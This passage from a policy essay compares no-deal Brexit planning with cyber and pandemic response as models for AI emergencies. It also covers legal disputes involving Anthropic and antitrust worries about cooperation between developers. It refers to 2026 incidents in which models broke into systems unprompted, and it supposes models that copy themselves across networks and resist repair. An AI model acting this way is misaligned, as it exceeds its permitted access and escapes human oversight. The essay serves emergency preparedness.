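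Courts have disagreed about the designations. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

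The dispute could slow the response to an emergency involving Claude. Anthropic's lawyers would want to check what its engineers shared with a government the company was fighting in court. Other developers might decide that disagreeing with officials is dangerous and become slower to volunteer bad news.

The government also has a serious argument. A military that relies on one company's model could lose it during a crisis if the company objected to how it was being used. Planners would give the military much the same advice as a hospital, which is to identify this risk early and use other suppliers. The majority judges accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But officials would need that same ability in an emergency if they wanted the company to restrict a model that had gone wrong.

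Cooperation has survived so far. In June an American official told Finley that Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies on a test in which its Mythos model found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours. The test suggests that working relationships can continue during a political quarrel, though specialists can cooperate more easily on a planned test than in a crisis.

The British transport department was in a similar position when it faced a lawsuit from Eurotunnel, whose trains the country would have badly needed after a no-deal exit. Governments and AI companies could agree now not to use anything shared during an emergency in their other disputes.

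### The lawsuit over slowing AI

Some useful emergency measures would require competitors to work together. These might include stopping similar models at the same time, warning one another about a flaw, or taking on a rival's hospital customers. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 could make companies nervous about cooperating in these ways. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

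Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks. If the case succeeds, or only drags on, company lawyers may tell engineers to stay off a joint call and may cut useful passages from safety reports. The subscribers' lawyers would presumably take an interest in Anthropic's September account of the intrusions, in which the company argued for a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to the pace of AI development.

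But competition law protects customers from companies that agree to hold back a product, and companies could easily use safety as an excuse for such an agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

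Guidance would probably be enough for emergencies, because an agreement to keep hospitals running for a week is very different from an agreement to delay new models for a year. Regulators could list in advance what competitors may discuss, and have an official join the call and keep a record of what they say. In March 2020, Britain quickly relaxed competition law so that supermarkets could share stock information, depots and staff. A government that waits for an AI emergency to begin may not have even a few days to change its rules.

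Congress could also affect what companies disclose. At the December hearing, House Democrats promised investigations and new rules, while Republicans first wanted to know where existing laws fell short. The main American law on computer crime requires intent, but in many of the incidents no person had asked a model to break in. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested making developers criminally liable. That would give them a strong reason to secure their tests, but an engineer who discovered an intrusion might then consult a lawyer before telling the victim. Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice partly addresses this problem by not treating a report of a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing.

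### Cyberattacks and pandemics as models

These differences raise the question of why anyone planning for AI should study no deal at all. The 2026 incidents were computer intrusions, and governments already have cyber security agencies that work around the clock. A model that copied itself from one network to another would spread somewhat like a virus, across borders and with no end date. Cyber attacks and pandemics have also happened, so there are records of what worked, whereas nobody tested Yellowhammer against a real shortage.

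Several governments and researchers have started from these models. China, for example, added AI to its general emergency plan. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as an event likely to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, a threshold they say is consistent with the top level of China's disaster relief plan. Somani and colleagues begin with ordinary cyber defences, such as firewalls and malware detection, which they call essential but possibly insufficient against a loss of control. They also recommend channels for developers' staff to report dangers, whistleblower protection, and better tracking of computing resources.

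| Model | Where it fits AI | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Fast; crosses borders; companies own most of the systems | Responders look for a human attacker; victims may notice nothing |
| Pandemic | Can spread without help; may have no end date | No company runs the virus or can switch it off |
| Software outage | Sudden loss of a service that many people use | The software does not resist repair |
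| No deal | Disputed for years; costly to prepare for; never came | Known date and cause; government was a party |

Cyber incident response is a better model than no-deal planning for the first hours of an AI emergency. It already has procedures for isolating computers and preserving evidence, and AISI relied on much the same skills in July. Pandemic experience is more useful for a danger that lasts and spreads, including one that cannot be recalled.

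No-deal planning adds evidence about the years before an emergency, especially when people disagree about whether it is coming. In most years the worst AI scenarios will not happen, and ministers will still have to justify spending money to prepare for them. The Brexit records show how doubt affected recruitment, how contracts for a particular date lost their value, and what other work stopped. Reviews of disasters that did happen contain much less about this, because afterwards hardly anyone argues that preparing was a waste.

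Other emergencies that did not happen when expected could provide similar evidence. Companies and governments spent heavily on fixing the millennium bug before 2000, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated. That case is technologically closer to AI, but the no-deal records describe the work inside one government in unusual detail, including what happened when the deadline moved.

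Brexit was also the government's own policy and an unusually divisive one. Dislike of it may explain some of the reluctance to volunteer, and officials might be more willing to prepare for an AI emergency that nobody had chosen. The new bipartisan caucus in Congress is a hopeful sign.

Even so, the dispute over AI has continued since the incidents. Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt for the developers' new models. Planners should not assume that a small emergency will persuade everyone to prepare for a large one.
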